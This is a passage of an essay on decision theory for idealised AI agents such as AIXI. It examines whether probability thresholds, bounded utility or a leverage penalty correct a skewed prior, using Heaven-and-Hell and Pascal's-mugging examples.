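With the threshold of 10⁻⁹ from the *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* discussion, the agent ignores Heaven and assigns Hell a probability of 1. The safe action is then worth 10⁻¹² and the other action is worth 0, so the agent plays safe forever. After a million rounds, it has collected a millionth of a unit of reward instead of a million units. All three versions of the rule give this result. A variant that Kosonen calls lexical discounting, in which the agent uses the neglected outcomes to break ties, would help only if the safe action gave exactly zero reward.

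A defender of discounting could answer that this is what the rule is for. Utility has no natural unit, so we can multiply every reward by 10¹² without changing the agent's choices. The safe action then gives a reward of 1, and the other gives a trillion with a probability of one in ten billion. An agent that turns this down looks a lot like Pascal refusing to hand his wallet to the mugger.

That is a fair description of the choice, but it shows how much the rule depends on the prior. Discounting a hypothesis is reasonable when its probability is low for a good reason. Pascal gave the mugger's story a low probability because it was absurd, whereas Heaven has a low probability because of a quirk in the prior. The agent cannot tell from the probability alone which kind of hypothesis it is considering.

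Suppose there are only two hypotheses, Heaven and Hell. Let p be the probability of Heaven and r the reward of the safe action. Without discounting, the agent tries the other action when p is greater than r. With naive or state discounting, p must also be at least t, so the agent explores in fewer cases. The one exception is when the probability of Hell is below t, because the agent then tries the other action even if r is greater than p. But if r is greater than p in this case, r is also above 1 − t, so the safe action already gives almost as much reward as Heaven. With Buffon's threshold, the agent would gain less than 0.0001 per round.

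Repeating the choice does not help. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, worries that someone who lives for a very long time could keep turning down the same small chance of a huge benefit and almost certainly miss out. He therefore applies the rule to whole policies instead of single choices. (He also cuts the most extreme utilities on each side back to a less extreme value instead of deleting them.) Applying the rule to policies works well for independent gambles, since someone who takes a one-in-ten-billion chance a hundred billion times will almost certainly win at least once. But the chance of being in Heaven is not independent across rounds. The agent is either there or not, so a policy of trying the other action in every round has the same 10⁻¹⁰ chance of success as trying it once.

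Discounting can also remove the only reason the agent has to abandon its policy π under the dogmatic prior. That reason is the weight of roughly ε that the prior keeps on the ordinary mixture ξ, alongside the environment that punishes departures. If ε is 10⁻¹⁰ and the best alternative has an expected reward of 0.5 under ξ, then without discounting, leaving π is worth about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, and the agent will leave once it expects less than that from π.

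With a threshold of 10⁻⁹, the agent ignores ξ. It values leaving π at exactly 0, so it follows π as long as it expects any reward from doing so. Wei Dai's trainer, who hoped to get the agent to leave π by withholding rewards, now cannot succeed, because a universal mixture always leaves some chance of future reward.

### Deleting a hypothesis and setting it aside

An agent can set every probability in its prior that falls below a threshold to zero, or it can keep all its probabilities and ignore the small ones each time it makes a choice. The first is much more drastic because, under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence. Rethink Priorities calls it foolish to lower one's credence to zero, and Nicholas Smith intends the agent to treat a small probability as zero only for the decision at hand.

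For someone like John, the difference could be large. Suppose he gives only a 10⁻¹⁰ probability to being healthy and uses a threshold of 10⁻⁹. Each negative test multiplies the odds that he is healthy by 19. If he sets the possibility aside but keeps updating it, one negative result raises its probability above the threshold, and after eight he thinks he is more likely healthy than not. If he deletes it at the start, he will keep taking medicine no matter how many tests come back negative.

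In *Bounding the Long Tail*, Razdan proposes that AI agents ignore any hypothesis less probable than a breakdown in their own reasoning. He claims that no evidence can bring such a hypothesis back, because a breakdown would always be the more likely explanation. This assumes that the evidence is as probable given a breakdown as it is given the hypothesis, which is often false. For example, if a hypothesis predicts a particular 20-digit number and that number appears, a random malfunction would have had only a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of producing it.

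In Heaven, however, the milder form of the rule does no better than the drastic one. The probability of Heaven stays at 10⁻¹⁰ after each safe reward, so the agent ignores it again in every round.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, observes that excluding a state distorts the value of every act that the state bears on, including acts far removed from the original decision. Suppose the agent could pay a fee of 10⁻¹³ to look behind a curtain and learn whether it is in Heaven. The information could be useful only if the agent is in Heaven, and the agent has excluded that possibility, so it would refuse to pay even this small fee.

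Setting hypotheses aside temporarily also makes the agent's plans inconsistent over time, which causes a problem that Kosonen considers among the most serious for discounting. A trader can push any probability below the threshold by mixing gambles, and so arrange a series of offers in which the agent pays for something it could have kept for free.

The same inconsistency can make our agent pay to avoid discovering Heaven. Suppose a light is certain to come on in Heaven and has a 1% chance of coming on in Hell. If the agent sees the light, the probability of Heaven rises to about 10⁻⁸, which is above the threshold, and the agent will try the other action. But today the agent ignores Heaven, so it assumes that if the light comes on, it will be in Hell and will lose its safe reward by trying the other action. It would therefore pay a small sum now to stop itself from reacting to the light.

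### Bad weight in many small pieces

Discounting does correct one kind of skewed prior. Suppose that instead of a single Hell with probability 0.95 there are ten billion hells, each with probability 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹, which differ only in what the agent observes while receiving no reward. Heaven still has probability 0.05. A threshold of 10⁻⁹ removes all the hells, so d is 0.95 and Heaven's weight becomes 0.05 ÷ (1 − 0.95), or 1. The agent then tries the other action and finds that it is in Heaven.

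Ignoring probabilities below a threshold corrects a fault that could easily occur in practice. Someone can imagine a great many disasters, each very unlikely, and add up their probabilities until doing anything new looks too dangerous. Ignoring each of these disasters is a sensible way to be able to act again. But the same method excludes good hypotheses just as easily if their assigned probabilities fall below the threshold.

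| How the agent lists its hypotheses | What survives a threshold of 10⁻⁹ | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| One Hell, one Heaven | Both | Plays safe |
| Ten billion hells, one Heaven | Heaven | Tries the other action |
| One Hell, ten billion heavens | Hell | Plays safe |
| Ten billion of each | Nothing | The rule gives no answer |

All four rows have the same rewards and the same total probability of being in some hell, 0.95, and differ only in their level of detail.

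Kosonen calls this the individuation problem, and it affects discounting with or without a skewed prior. Pruss imagines a lottery that pays a whole number of dollars, chosen at random between −1 and some very large N. The lottery is obviously worth playing, but every single prize has a probability below the threshold, so an agent that ignores improbable prizes has nothing left to evaluate. The dogmatic prior has the same ambiguity. With ε = 0.01, the mixture ξ counted as a single hypothesis has a weight of about 0.0099, which is well above a threshold of 10⁻⁹. If the agent counts each environment in ξ separately, it drops every one whose shortest program is longer than 23 bits.

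The usual solution to the individuation problem is to count outcomes as the same if the agent is indifferent between them. This protects good hypotheses, because ten billion equally pleasant heavens become one outcome with a probability of 0.05. But the ten billion hells all give a reward of 0, so they also become one outcome, with a probability of 0.95, and the agent goes back to playing it safe. This solution therefore removes the one benefit that discounting had for this agent. If the hells gave minutely different rewards, they would count separately again, and the agent's future would depend on differences too small for it to care about.

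Tail discounting avoids the problem more neatly because it depends only on how outcomes rank, not on how finely the agent describes them. Beckstead and Thomas developed it partly for that reason. However, it removes at most 2t of probability from any option, which changes the option's value by at most t if utilities lie between 0 and 1. In the Heaven and Hell case, the other action's value is 0.05 below the safe one's, a gap 500 times Buffon's threshold. Tail discounting can therefore do almost nothing about a large amount of bad probability, however many pieces it is split into.

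State discounting can also make the agent's choice depend on options it will never take. In one form that Kosonen discusses, the agent redefines its states for each set of options, separating two possibilities whenever some option would give different rewards in them. Suppose the probability of Heaven is 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, slightly above the threshold, and the safe action gives a reward of 10⁻¹², as before. The agent tries the other action. If we add a poor third action whose reward depends on which of two equally probable kinds of Heaven the agent is in, Heaven becomes two states with a probability of 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ each. Both are below the threshold, so the agent ignores them and takes the safe action.

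Comparing options two at a time prevents this, but it can produce cyclic preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. A more selective procedure, which ignores only some small probabilities, risks either the same cycles or the fanatical verdicts that the agent adopted discounting to avoid.

### Is a high credence any more trustworthy?

The arguments so far take the agent's probabilities as given. Rethink Priorities instead defends ignoring low probabilities on the grounds that the probabilities themselves are faulty. It distinguishes chances within a model of the world from credences about which model is true. At a well-run casino, a roulette wheel has a known chance of 18 in 38 of landing on red. At an unfamiliar casino, a gambler might think the wheel is equally likely to be fair or to always land on black. The gambler would then give red a probability of about 24%, which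 partly reflects ignorance about the wheel.

Very low credences about models tend to be what Monton calls amorphous. For example, nobody has evidence precise enough to tell whether a mugger has a one in a billion or a one in two billion chance of being honest. If the evidence settles a probability only to within some margin, a rational agent need not base its decisions on differences smaller than that margin, and may treat a low enough probability as zero. An advantage of this account is that the threshold is no longer arbitrary, since it depends on how precise the evidence is.

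The probabilities of Heaven and Hell are credences about models, so the defence applies to both, not just the low one. Rethink Priorities accepts that any probability can be rounded, and that 0.50001 may become 0.5 for the same reason that 0.00001 may become 0. The two probabilities must also add up to 1, so assigning 0.05 to Heaven and 0.95 to Hell is a single judgement, and an agent with no grounds for the 0.05 has none for the 0.95 either.

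A small margin of error still matters more for low credences than for high ones. An error of 0.001 makes a credence of 10⁻¹⁰ meaningless but barely affects one of 0.95. If the agent's prior were roughly right and only its fine details were unreliable, it would make sense to distrust the low credences and use the high ones.

With a skewed prior, the error goes beyond the fine details of the agent's credence. Even after a million rounds of playing safe, the agent's evidence is compatible with any probability for Hell between 0 and 1. Its credence of 0.95 is therefore as amorphous as a credence can be, judged by how well the evidence discriminates. John would also have reached 95% if he had started at 50% and tested positive, but his figure would have come from a test that can tell the sick from the healthy. The agent's figure comes from its programming language, and the agent has never made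 an observation that could have changed it.

A high credence deserves more trust than a low one if and only if evidence made it high. To be consistent, someone who rounds down unsupported low credences should also limit unsupported high ones, which would change the prior itself.

Rethink Priorities considers other things an agent might do with an amorphous credence. One is to let its estimates fall back towards the prior when evidence is scarce, which moderates extreme estimates if the prior is sensible. That doesn't help here, because the prior is the problem and the agent would return to 0.95. Another is to act on any credence the evidence allows, choosing among them by how bad the possible mistakes would be. Rethink Priorities uses this approach in its hardest case, an anti-asteroid missile whose chance of working is somewhere between zero and 1 in 900 million. Rounding that chance down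 to zero seems reckless, since wasting a missile is far better than losing the Earth.

By the same reasoning, our agent has reason to explore. It loses 0.9 per round if it wrongly plays safe, but only 0.1 if it wrongly tries the other action. If the safe action paid 0.9 instead, the agent would keep playing safe and not learn that it is in Heaven. In either case, the argument no longer relies on the threshold or on the assumption that the agent must act on the single prior it started with.

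A threshold on something other than probability might seem more promising. Martin Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* would let an agent ignore abnormal possibilities, meaning those that would call for special explanation if they turned out to be true. In his motivating example, a shopper is choosing between two grocers, and the route to one carries a very slightly higher risk of hitting a diplomat's car and so, indirectly, of starting a nuclear war. The shopper may ignore this risk because a shopping trip that ended in nuclear war would call for special explanation, not because the risk's probability falls below some number.

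Abnormality and probability are separate measures, so the definition allows a state to be both abnormal and probable. If Hell were abnormal, the agent could drop it despite its probability of 0.95, and would then be certain that it was in Heaven. No other rule of this kind could remove a single high-probability hypothesis while keeping a less probable one.

Whether it would do so depends on the agent's evidence, and one of Martin Smith's cases suggests it would not. Building materials sometimes emit radon, a radioactive gas, but usually very little. Smith argues that low average levels alone do not entitle anyone to ignore the possibility that a particular batch is dangerous, because a dangerous batch would need no special explanation. It would need one if thorough testing had found the batch safe. Our agent has never tested the other action, and everything it has observed is what it would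 have observed in Hell. Even if Hell did count as abnormal, Smith allows an agent to choose by ordinary expected utility instead, so the agent could permissibly keep avoiding the other action.

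## Putting a limit on utility

A limit on utility restricts how much the agent can gain or lose under each hypothesis. The agent still considers every hypothesis, however improbable, whereas a threshold makes it ignore some. The scale of utility is arbitrary, so we can set the minimum at 0 and the maximum at 1.

### What the limit achieves

To compare two acts X and Y, the agent takes the difference in utility between them under each hypothesis h, multiplies it by the weight of h, and adds up the results:

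EU(X) − EU(Y) = Σ w(h) × [u(X, h) − u(Y, h)]

With utilities between 0 and 1, the difference in brackets is at most 1, so a hypothesis of weight w can shift the comparison by at most w. Bostrom's Pascal gave a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ to the mugger keeping his promise. On a bounded scale, however much the mugger promised, Pascal would hand over his wallet only if it was worth less than 10⁻¹⁶ of the distance between the worst possible outcome and the best.

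The limit does not completely protect an agent from the mugger. As Kosonen points out, a tiny chance of the best possible outcome is still worth something, so the agent would always pay some small sum for it, and a mugger who kept coming back could collect that sum repeatedly. The limit also has to be fairly low. If Pascal's utility rose in proportion to his happy days and stopped rising at 10²⁰ of them, it would be bounded, but he would still accept the offer of 10¹⁸.

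One advantage of limiting utility over using a threshold is that the result doesn't depend on how finely the agent divides up its hypotheses. Ten billion hells with a total weight of 0.95 can shift the comparison by up to 0.95, the same as a single Hell of that weight.

Decision theorists also have a reason to limit utility that doesn't depend on muggers. Continuity, a standard axiom of expected utility theory, requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then a gamble between X and Z is worse than Y when the probability of X is low enough. Without a limit on utility, X could be a gamble with infinite expected utility, like the St. Petersburg game. Any chance of playing it, however small, would then also have infinite expected utility and would be better than Y, violating Continuity. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises a more intuitive argument by the economist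 Robert Aumann. If utility had no limit, then however small the probability of winning, there would be a prize good enough to make the gamble preferable to a long and happy life, even if losing meant a much worse outcome.

### Why unlimited utility fails under a universal prior

De Blanc's proof that unlimited utility leaves expected utilities undefined under a universal prior gives a more basic reason for a limit. His first version, in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), concerns an agent that gives an unknown environment a number and gets a number back. He made three assumptions:

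- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits the finitely many results it has seen so far.
- Each of these functions has a positive probability, and some computable function gives a positive lower bound on those probabilities.
- The agent's utility depends on the number it gets back, and the size of that utility, positive or negative, is always at least the value of some computable function that has no upper limit.

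Expected utility is the sum of probability times utility. For any input the agent has not yet tried, a computable utility function makes this sum converge if and only if the function is bounded.

The proof uses a function B(n), the largest output that any of the first n programs produces. B grows so fast that it exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each n, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that fits all the data so far and whose utility is at least B(n) in magnitude. By the second assumption, the probability of this hypothesis is at least 1 divided by some computable function of n. Since B exceeds that function infinitely often, infinitely many terms of the sum are at least 1 in magnitude, so the sum does not converge.

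A draft note called *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* gives the more concrete example of a program that contains a record of everything the agent has observed so far, then simulates a long happy human life m↑↑↑m times. The record makes the program long, but the record's length is the same for every m. Specifying m takes only about log m more bits, so the prior falls in proportion to 1/m. Moving from m = 1 to m = 3 cuts the prior to a third, while the number of happy lives rises from one to 3↑↑↑3. If utility is proportional to the number of happy lives, the sum diverges.

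De Blanc extended the result to agents that act repeatedly, as AIXI does, in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009). If utility has no upper limit, in a sense that a program can verify, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility has no lower limit either, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. The result assumes that the agent cares only about its own perceptions, which de Blanc compares to a person who cares about perceiving family and friends but not about the people themselves. The result might not hold for an agent that cared about something other than its perceptions or considered fewer hypotheses, and it does not hold for some uncomputable utility functions. De Blanc suggests that the simplest solution may be a bounded utility function, which guarantees that expected utility converges.

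His assumptions do not distinguish a sensible prior from a skewed one. The dogmatic prior keeps a fixed fraction of every weight in an ordinary universal prior, so if the ordinary prior has a computable lower bound, the dogmatic prior has one too. Under either prior, therefore, expected utilities do not converge when utility is unlimited, and limiting utility fixes this. But convergence guarantees only that the agent's expected utilities exist. With the dogmatic prior and bounded utility, continuing to follow π still has the highest expected utility.

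The limit also creates ethical problems. According to total utilitarianism, one population is better than another if it contains more well-being in total. That total could be arbitrarily large, so a bounded utility function must give less and less weight to additional well-being. Kosonen proves that combining total utilitarianism with bounded utility violates ex ante Pareto, the principle that a prospect is better if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. Suppose a coin toss determines whether the world is full of happy people or nearly empty. One option gives Ann 3 units of well-being if the world is full, and another gives her 2 if it is nearly empty. Nobody else is affected, and the first option is better for Ann. But the full world is already close to the limit, so 3 units add less utility there than 2 units add in the nearly empty world, and an agent with bounded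 utility prefers the second option. Kosonen does not count this in favor of probability discounting, which violates the same principle.

### How much weight a bad hypothesis needs

A hypothesis of weight w can shift the comparison by at most w. In the Heaven and Hell case, the agent gives Hell a weight of 0.95, so Hell can still shift the comparison by up to 0.95. Whether that is enough to decide the comparison depends on what is at stake under the other hypotheses.

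Let B be the amount by which the safe action is better than the other action if the bad hypothesis is true, and G the amount by which the other action is better, on average, if it is false. The safe action has the higher expected utility when

w × B > (1 − w) × G

or, rearranged,

w > G ÷ (B + G)

In the Heaven and Hell case, B is 0.1 and G is 0.9, so Hell determines the choice at any weight above 0.9. The same formula applies to John and Pascal if paying the mugger is treated as the safe action. The table uses a scale from 0 to 1 for all their utilities, with Pascal's wallet assumed to be worth a millionth of the scale.

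| Case | B | G | Weight needed | Actual weight | Does the bad hypothesis decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heaven and Hell | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | Yes |
| John, after one negative test | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Pascal and the mugger | At most 1 | 0.000001 | At least about 0.000001 | 10⁻¹⁶ | No |

Without a limit, the mugger can make B as large as he likes, which pushes the weight he needs towards zero. With a limit, B is at most 1, so he needs a weight of at least G ÷ (1 + G). That protects Pascal, but a hypothesis can still exceed the required weight. If B is 1, one act has the best possible outcome under the bad hypothesis and the other has the worst. Any weight above one half then decides the choice, because G is also at most 1.

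Leike and Hutter's theorem about the dogmatic prior already applies to bounded utility, because *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* assumes rewards between 0 and 1.

The upper limit helps keep the agent trapped, because it caps what leaving π could be worth. Similarly, in the Heaven and Hell case, if Heaven gave a reward of 3 per round, the other action would be worth 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 and the agent would try it. If we capped that reward at 1, the agent would go back to playing safe.

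Later work on AIXI still keeps utility bounded. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace rewards with any continuous utility function of the agent's whole history, and prove that an optimal policy exists. Continuity means roughly that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to utility. Since the agent has finitely many possible actions and percepts, any such function is bounded. The agent could still have a dogmatic prior, as long as the environment could punish it with a history of low utility.

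### Tightening the limit

Lowering the limit by shrinking every utility by the same factor does not change the agent's choice, because B and G shrink by that factor too and the weight needed stays the same. With rewards between 0 and 0.001, for example, the safe action is worth 0.0001 and the other action 0.00005, so the agent still chooses the safe action.

Flattening only the extremes does change the ratio of B to G. Suppose we apply the change to the reward in each round of the Heaven and Hell case:

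| Change to the rewards | B | G | Weight Hell needs | What the agent does when Hell has weight 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | Plays safe |
| Rewards above 0.5 count as 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.80 | Plays safe |
| Square root of each reward | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.68 | Plays safe |
| Rewards below 0.06 count as 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.96 | Tries the other action |
| Square of each reward | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | Tries the other action |

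Flattening the top makes the problem worse because it reduces what the agent could gain in Heaven. Flattening the bottom helps by making Hell seem less bad, but the floor must be higher the more weight Hell has. At a weight of 0.95 it has to be above about 0.053, and at 0.99 above about 0.091. As the weight approaches 1, the floor has to approach 0.1, the reward of the safe action. An agent with that floor considers Hell no worse than the safe action, so it would walk into a real Hell even if it had excellent evidence of the danger.

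No floor works against every skewed prior, either. Once we choose a floor and a ceiling, we can rescale the utilities between them to run from 0 to 1 again. Leike and Hutter's theorem then applies to the new scale, so any policy whose expected utility under the ordinary mixture is above the floor has a dogmatic prior that makes the agent stick to that policy.

In practice, a bounded utility function has to flatten both ends, since both large gains and large losses must eventually count for less. Suppose the agent measures gains and losses from the safe action. The other action then gains 0.9 per round in Heaven and loses 0.1 in Hell. One function that flattens both ends equally gives a change of x the utility

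x ÷ (s + |x|)

where a smaller s makes the flattening start sooner. With s = 0.1, the gain counts as 0.9 and the loss as 0.5, so Hell needs a weight of only about 0.64. As s falls towards zero, gain and loss both count as almost 1 and the weight needed falls towards one half. An agent with such a utility function is easier to trap than one whose utility is simply proportional to reward.

The same function helps when the bad hypothesis involves a vast loss. Suppose a prior gives a weight of 0.2, for no good reason, to a hypothesis on which exploring loses 1,000 units, and exploring otherwise gains 1. Without flattening, a weight of only about 0.001 is enough to stop the agent from exploring. With s = 1, it takes a weight of about 0.33, so the agent explores. A limit on utility can therefore correct a moderately skewed prior when the stakes are vast. But if more is at stake on the bad hypothesis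 than on the alternatives, this kind of flattening can never raise the weight needed above one half, so it would not help if the prior gave that hypothesis a weight of 0.95.

### Trading probability for utility

Expected utility depends on probability and utility only through their product. One participant in *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* noted that this makes the line between an agent's prior and its utility function ambiguous, because we can change both together without changing any of the agent's choices. The comment was about updateless decision theory, in which an agent uses its prior to choose a whole policy, but the point also holds for an agent that updates, because Bayes' rule multiplies each product by the same likelihood whichever prior and utility function we use.

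To apply this to the Heaven and Hell case, replace the skewed prior with an even one, multiply all utilities in Hell by 1.9, and multiply all utilities in Heaven by 0.1. The safe action is worth

0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.1

and the other action is worth 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05, exactly as before. So the agent that is 95% sure of Hell behaves exactly like one that thinks Heaven and Hell equally likely but cares 19 times as much about what happens to it in Hell. Its choices alone cannot tell us which description is right, a difficulty that decision theorists call the problem of state-dependent utility.

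A skewed prior can still be a fault, even though caring more about one world than another is not obviously a mistake. Another participant in the discussion insisted that probabilities exist to make predictions and have nothing to do with how much anyone cares about a world. On that view, a prior that gives the actual world a low probability is bad, whatever the agent values. In the Heaven and Hell case, we also know which description is right, because the example stipulates that a unit of reward counts the same in both worlds.

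The redescription also helps explain why a limit on utility does not correct the skewed prior. With the even prior, the agent's utilities run from 0 to 0.19, well within the limit. The skew appears mainly as a lack of interest in Heaven, and limiting utility does not make the agent care more about anything.

If we start from a different prior, the same agent looks like a victim of Pascal's mugging. Suppose a sensible prior would give Hell a probability of 10⁻⁹. To reproduce the agent's choices, we have to multiply its utilities in Hell by 950 million and those in Heaven by about 0.05. The safe action then has a utility of 95 million in Hell, and the agent plays safe because of this tiny probability of a vast utility. Capping utility at 1 would make the agent choose the other action, which would have an expected utility of about 0.05, compared with about 0.005 for the safe one. But we can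 only describe the agent this way if we already know the sensible prior, in which case we could just give the agent that prior.

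## Penalising hypotheses that claim great influence

The leverage penalty changes the agent's prior by giving a lower probability to any hypothesis on which the agent could affect a great many people. The agent then updates and maximises expected utility as usual. When the problem is a skewed prior, this remedy at least changes the part that is at fault, whereas a probability threshold and a limit on utility leave the prior as it was.

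*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* applies Hanson's reasoning to a mugger who threatens 20 quadrillion people. If the threat is real, one person's decision determines what happens to all of them, and hardly any of the 20 quadrillion can be in that person's position. So an agent should initially assign a probability of about 1 in 20 quadrillion to being that person.

*Pascal's Muggle* makes this more exact by allowing for shared responsibility. Suppose that at most 10 people can count as solely responsible for any event, and that at most 10 events can largely settle one person's fate. A list pairing each person with everyone who settled their fate then has at most 100 entries per person, or 100M entries in a world of M people. Anyone who settled the fates of X people appears in at least X entries, so at most 100M ÷ X people can have that much influence. A randomly chosen agent therefore has at most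 a 100/X chance of being one of them.

The table starts with an assumed one in a billion chance that the mugger's story is true, before any penalty for influence, and divides that by the number of people. It leaves out the factor of 100, which makes little difference when X is vast.

| People the mugger offers to save | Expected lives saved, no penalty | Expected lives saved, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
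| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 billion | 0.000000001 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 10⁹¹ | 0.000000001 |

With the penalty, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. He can improve his offer only by making his story more believable.

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* also argues that the prior should be inversely proportional to the size of the promise. If it fell more slowly, a large enough promise would still persuade the agent to pay. If it fell faster, the agent might refuse to pay $20 for one large promise but agree to pay a penny 2,000 times for 2,000 small ones that add up to the same amount.

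A penalty based on the number of people affected does not help against Bostrom's mugger, who promises the 10¹⁸ happy days to Pascal himself. Yudkowsky suggests counting points in a network of causes and effects instead of people. That would cover Pascal's future days, but the penalty would then depend on how we divide up the network.

### Adding a penalty for complexity

Penalising hypotheses in proportion to the influence they claim is not enough to keep the expected value finite. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 1/N to being able to save exactly N people, for every N above some large number. Each possibility adds N × 1/N = 1 to the expected number of lives saved, and there are infinitely many possibilities, so the total is infinite. The probabilities also add up to more than 1.

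Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the length penalty of Solomonoff induction. If K(h) is again the length of the shortest program for hypothesis h, and N(h) is the number of people the agent could affect, the combined weight is

w(h) = 2^(−K(h)) ÷ N(h)

To get expected lives, we multiply each weight by up to N(h), which cancels the division by N(h). The total is therefore at most the sum of 2^(−K(h)), which is at most 1. If the mugger's story takes 100 bits to specify, it adds less than 10⁻³⁰ of a life, even if he promises to save 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

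The combined penalty avoids the infinite and undefined expected utilities in de Blanc's theorem without limiting utility, at least when utility is proportional to the number of people helped. His proof requires a computable lower bound on the probabilities. The combined penalty rules out such a bound because short programs can specify numbers of people that grow faster than any computable function, and the weights shrink correspondingly fast.

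### Refusing strong evidence

Yudkowsky's main worry is that such an agent could never learn that it has great influence. Suppose the mugger tears a hole in the sky and shows the agent a button that he says will save a googolplex lives. The agent can come to believe that the mugger has extraordinary powers. But its prior for being able to save a googolplex people is about one in a googolplex, and overcoming that would take evidence that favours the hypothesis by a factor of about a googolplex, or 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰. Yudkowsky generously estimates that a century of sensory experience could favour one hypothesis over another by a factor of at most 10 to the power of 10²⁶.

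The same thing can happen without a mugger. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a physicist finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. The equations also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex people, whose existence depends on what people on Earth do now. A colleague who applies the leverage penalty says the equations must be wrong.

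Evidence can overcome the penalty much more easily when the numbers are smaller. Yudkowsky supposes that the galaxies within reach could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that their future depends on the roughly 10¹¹ humans who have ever lived. The prior probability of being one of those humans is then about 10⁻⁶⁸. About 226 bits of evidence can overcome a prior this low, and our eyes send the brain about a megabit per second, so looking around a room is enough, as long as very few beings elsewhere have similar experiences.

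Even with the larger numbers, the agent may act sensibly. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest, and he has promised to save 3↑↑↑3 people. The probability that he will save them rises from 1/3↑↑↑3 to a billion times that. Multiplied by 3↑↑↑3 lives, this gives an expected value of a billion lives saved, so the agent pays. It responds in exact proportion to the evidence, while remaining virtually certain that its five dollars will do nothing. Yudkowsky finds this "a bit suspicious" and says he would instead conclude that his prior had been wrong.

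### The penalty in Hell

In the Heaven and Hell case, the agent's actions affect nobody else, so N is 1 for both hypotheses. The penalty therefore changes neither weight, and the agent still plays safe. The penalty doesn't change the dogmatic prior either, since the environment that punishes departures from π affects only the agent.

Counting rounds instead of people does not help, because the counting argument relies on great influence being rare. In Hell a single action can ruin a million later rounds, but this influence is not rare, since the agent could take that action in any round until it first does so. Similarly, people could end their lives on any day, and nobody thinks it a strange coincidence to be in that position today.

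In a modified example, taking the other action in Hell also ruins a million people, each of whom would otherwise receive 0.1 per round. Heaven still concerns only the agent. If the programming language treats the two hypotheses equally, the penalty reduces the odds of Hell to Heaven to one in a million. But a language in which Hell's shortest program is b bits shorter than Heaven's multiplies those odds by 2^b. Since 2²⁰ is about 1.05 million, a difference of 20 bits, or about two and a half characters of typed text, cancels the penalty. With eight billion people, cancelling the penalty takes 33 bits.

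If the agent cares only about its own reward, it plays safe only when the odds against Heaven are more than 9 to 1. If it cares equally about the million others, it plays safe at much lower odds, because it has more to lose in Hell.

| Bits by which the language favours Hell | Odds of Hell to Heaven after the penalty | Agent that cares about its own reward | Agent that cares about all million people |
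|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | Tries the other action | Tries the other action |
| 4 | 16 to 1,000,000 | Tries the other action | Plays safe |
| 20 | About 1 to 1 | Tries the other action | Plays safe |
| 24 | About 17 to 1 | Plays safe | Plays safe |

For the agent in the last column, a bias of four bits is enough, as in the original case with nobody else involved. This is because the penalty divides Hell's weight by a million, which cancels the millionfold increase in the stakes from the agent's concern for others. The penalty is still useful, since without it this agent would play safe even if Hell's program were 16 bits *longer* than Heaven's. It removes the extra influence of high stakes, as intended, but doesn't reduce the effect of the bias in the language.

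The penalty depends on how many people the agent could affect if a hypothesis were true. A skewed prior is a problem because it gives a hypothesis weight that nothing supports, which can happen whether the hypothesis concerns one person or a billion. The penalty therefore corrects the skew only if the overweighted hypothesis happens to involve enough influence, and it reduces the weight of a well-supported hypothesis involving the same influence by just as much.

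### When the penalty skews a good prior

The penalty can also create a skewed prior. Suppose a sensible prior gives Heaven and Hell equal weight. In this version of Heaven, the other action gives a reward of 1 per round to a million people, including the agent. Hell affects only the agent. The penalty makes Hell about a million times as probable as Heaven. For an agent that cares about its own reward, the other action is now worth about 0.000001, so the agent plays safe forever. Without the penalty, it would have tried the other action at once.

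An agent that cares about all million people would still try it, because the expected reward is about 1. But multiplying by the number of people corrects the agent's choice only where the size of the benefit matters. It doesn't correct the belief, which other decisions may depend on.

Critics of the penalty illustrate this with a side bet. After tearing open the sky, the mugger adds that if he is telling the truth about the 3↑↑↑3 lives, then some unlikely claim X is also true. Later, someone else offers the agent a bet on X. Most people would think they had learned something about X and might risk a little money at good odds. An agent with the leverage penalty is still practically certain that the mugger was lying about the lives, so his remark barely changes the probability it assigns to X.

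The dark energy example has the same structure as the original Heaven and Hell case. The colleague could accept the equations but add a rule that something will always stop anyone from using dark energy to support more people. The extra rule might take a few hundred bits to state, yet the penalty would favour this version by a factor of about a googolplex. Both versions predict the same telescope data, so this data cannot change their relative probability. If the equations are true without the extra rule, the penalty has given nearly all the weight to the false version.

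Climate policy is a less exotic example. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that, since any fix for global warming would affect everyone who lives in the coming centuries, the penalty would put the chance that humanity can do anything about it at one in hundreds of billions or trillions. This objection to the prior is weaker than it sounds, because overcoming odds of one in a trillion takes only about 40 bits of evidence, which ordinary facts about who we are and when we live can easily supply. The physicist's colleague is much worse off, since no possible evidence is strong enough to overcome the penalty in that case.

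Yudkowsky would let an agent escape by reconsidering its prior if it ever saw something as astonishing as a hole in the sky. But that conflicts with having such a low prior in the first place. Suppose the agent thinks it has a 10⁻¹² chance of seeing the sky open, and would then give the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of being honest. The laws of probability require its present probability for the mugger's honesty to be at least

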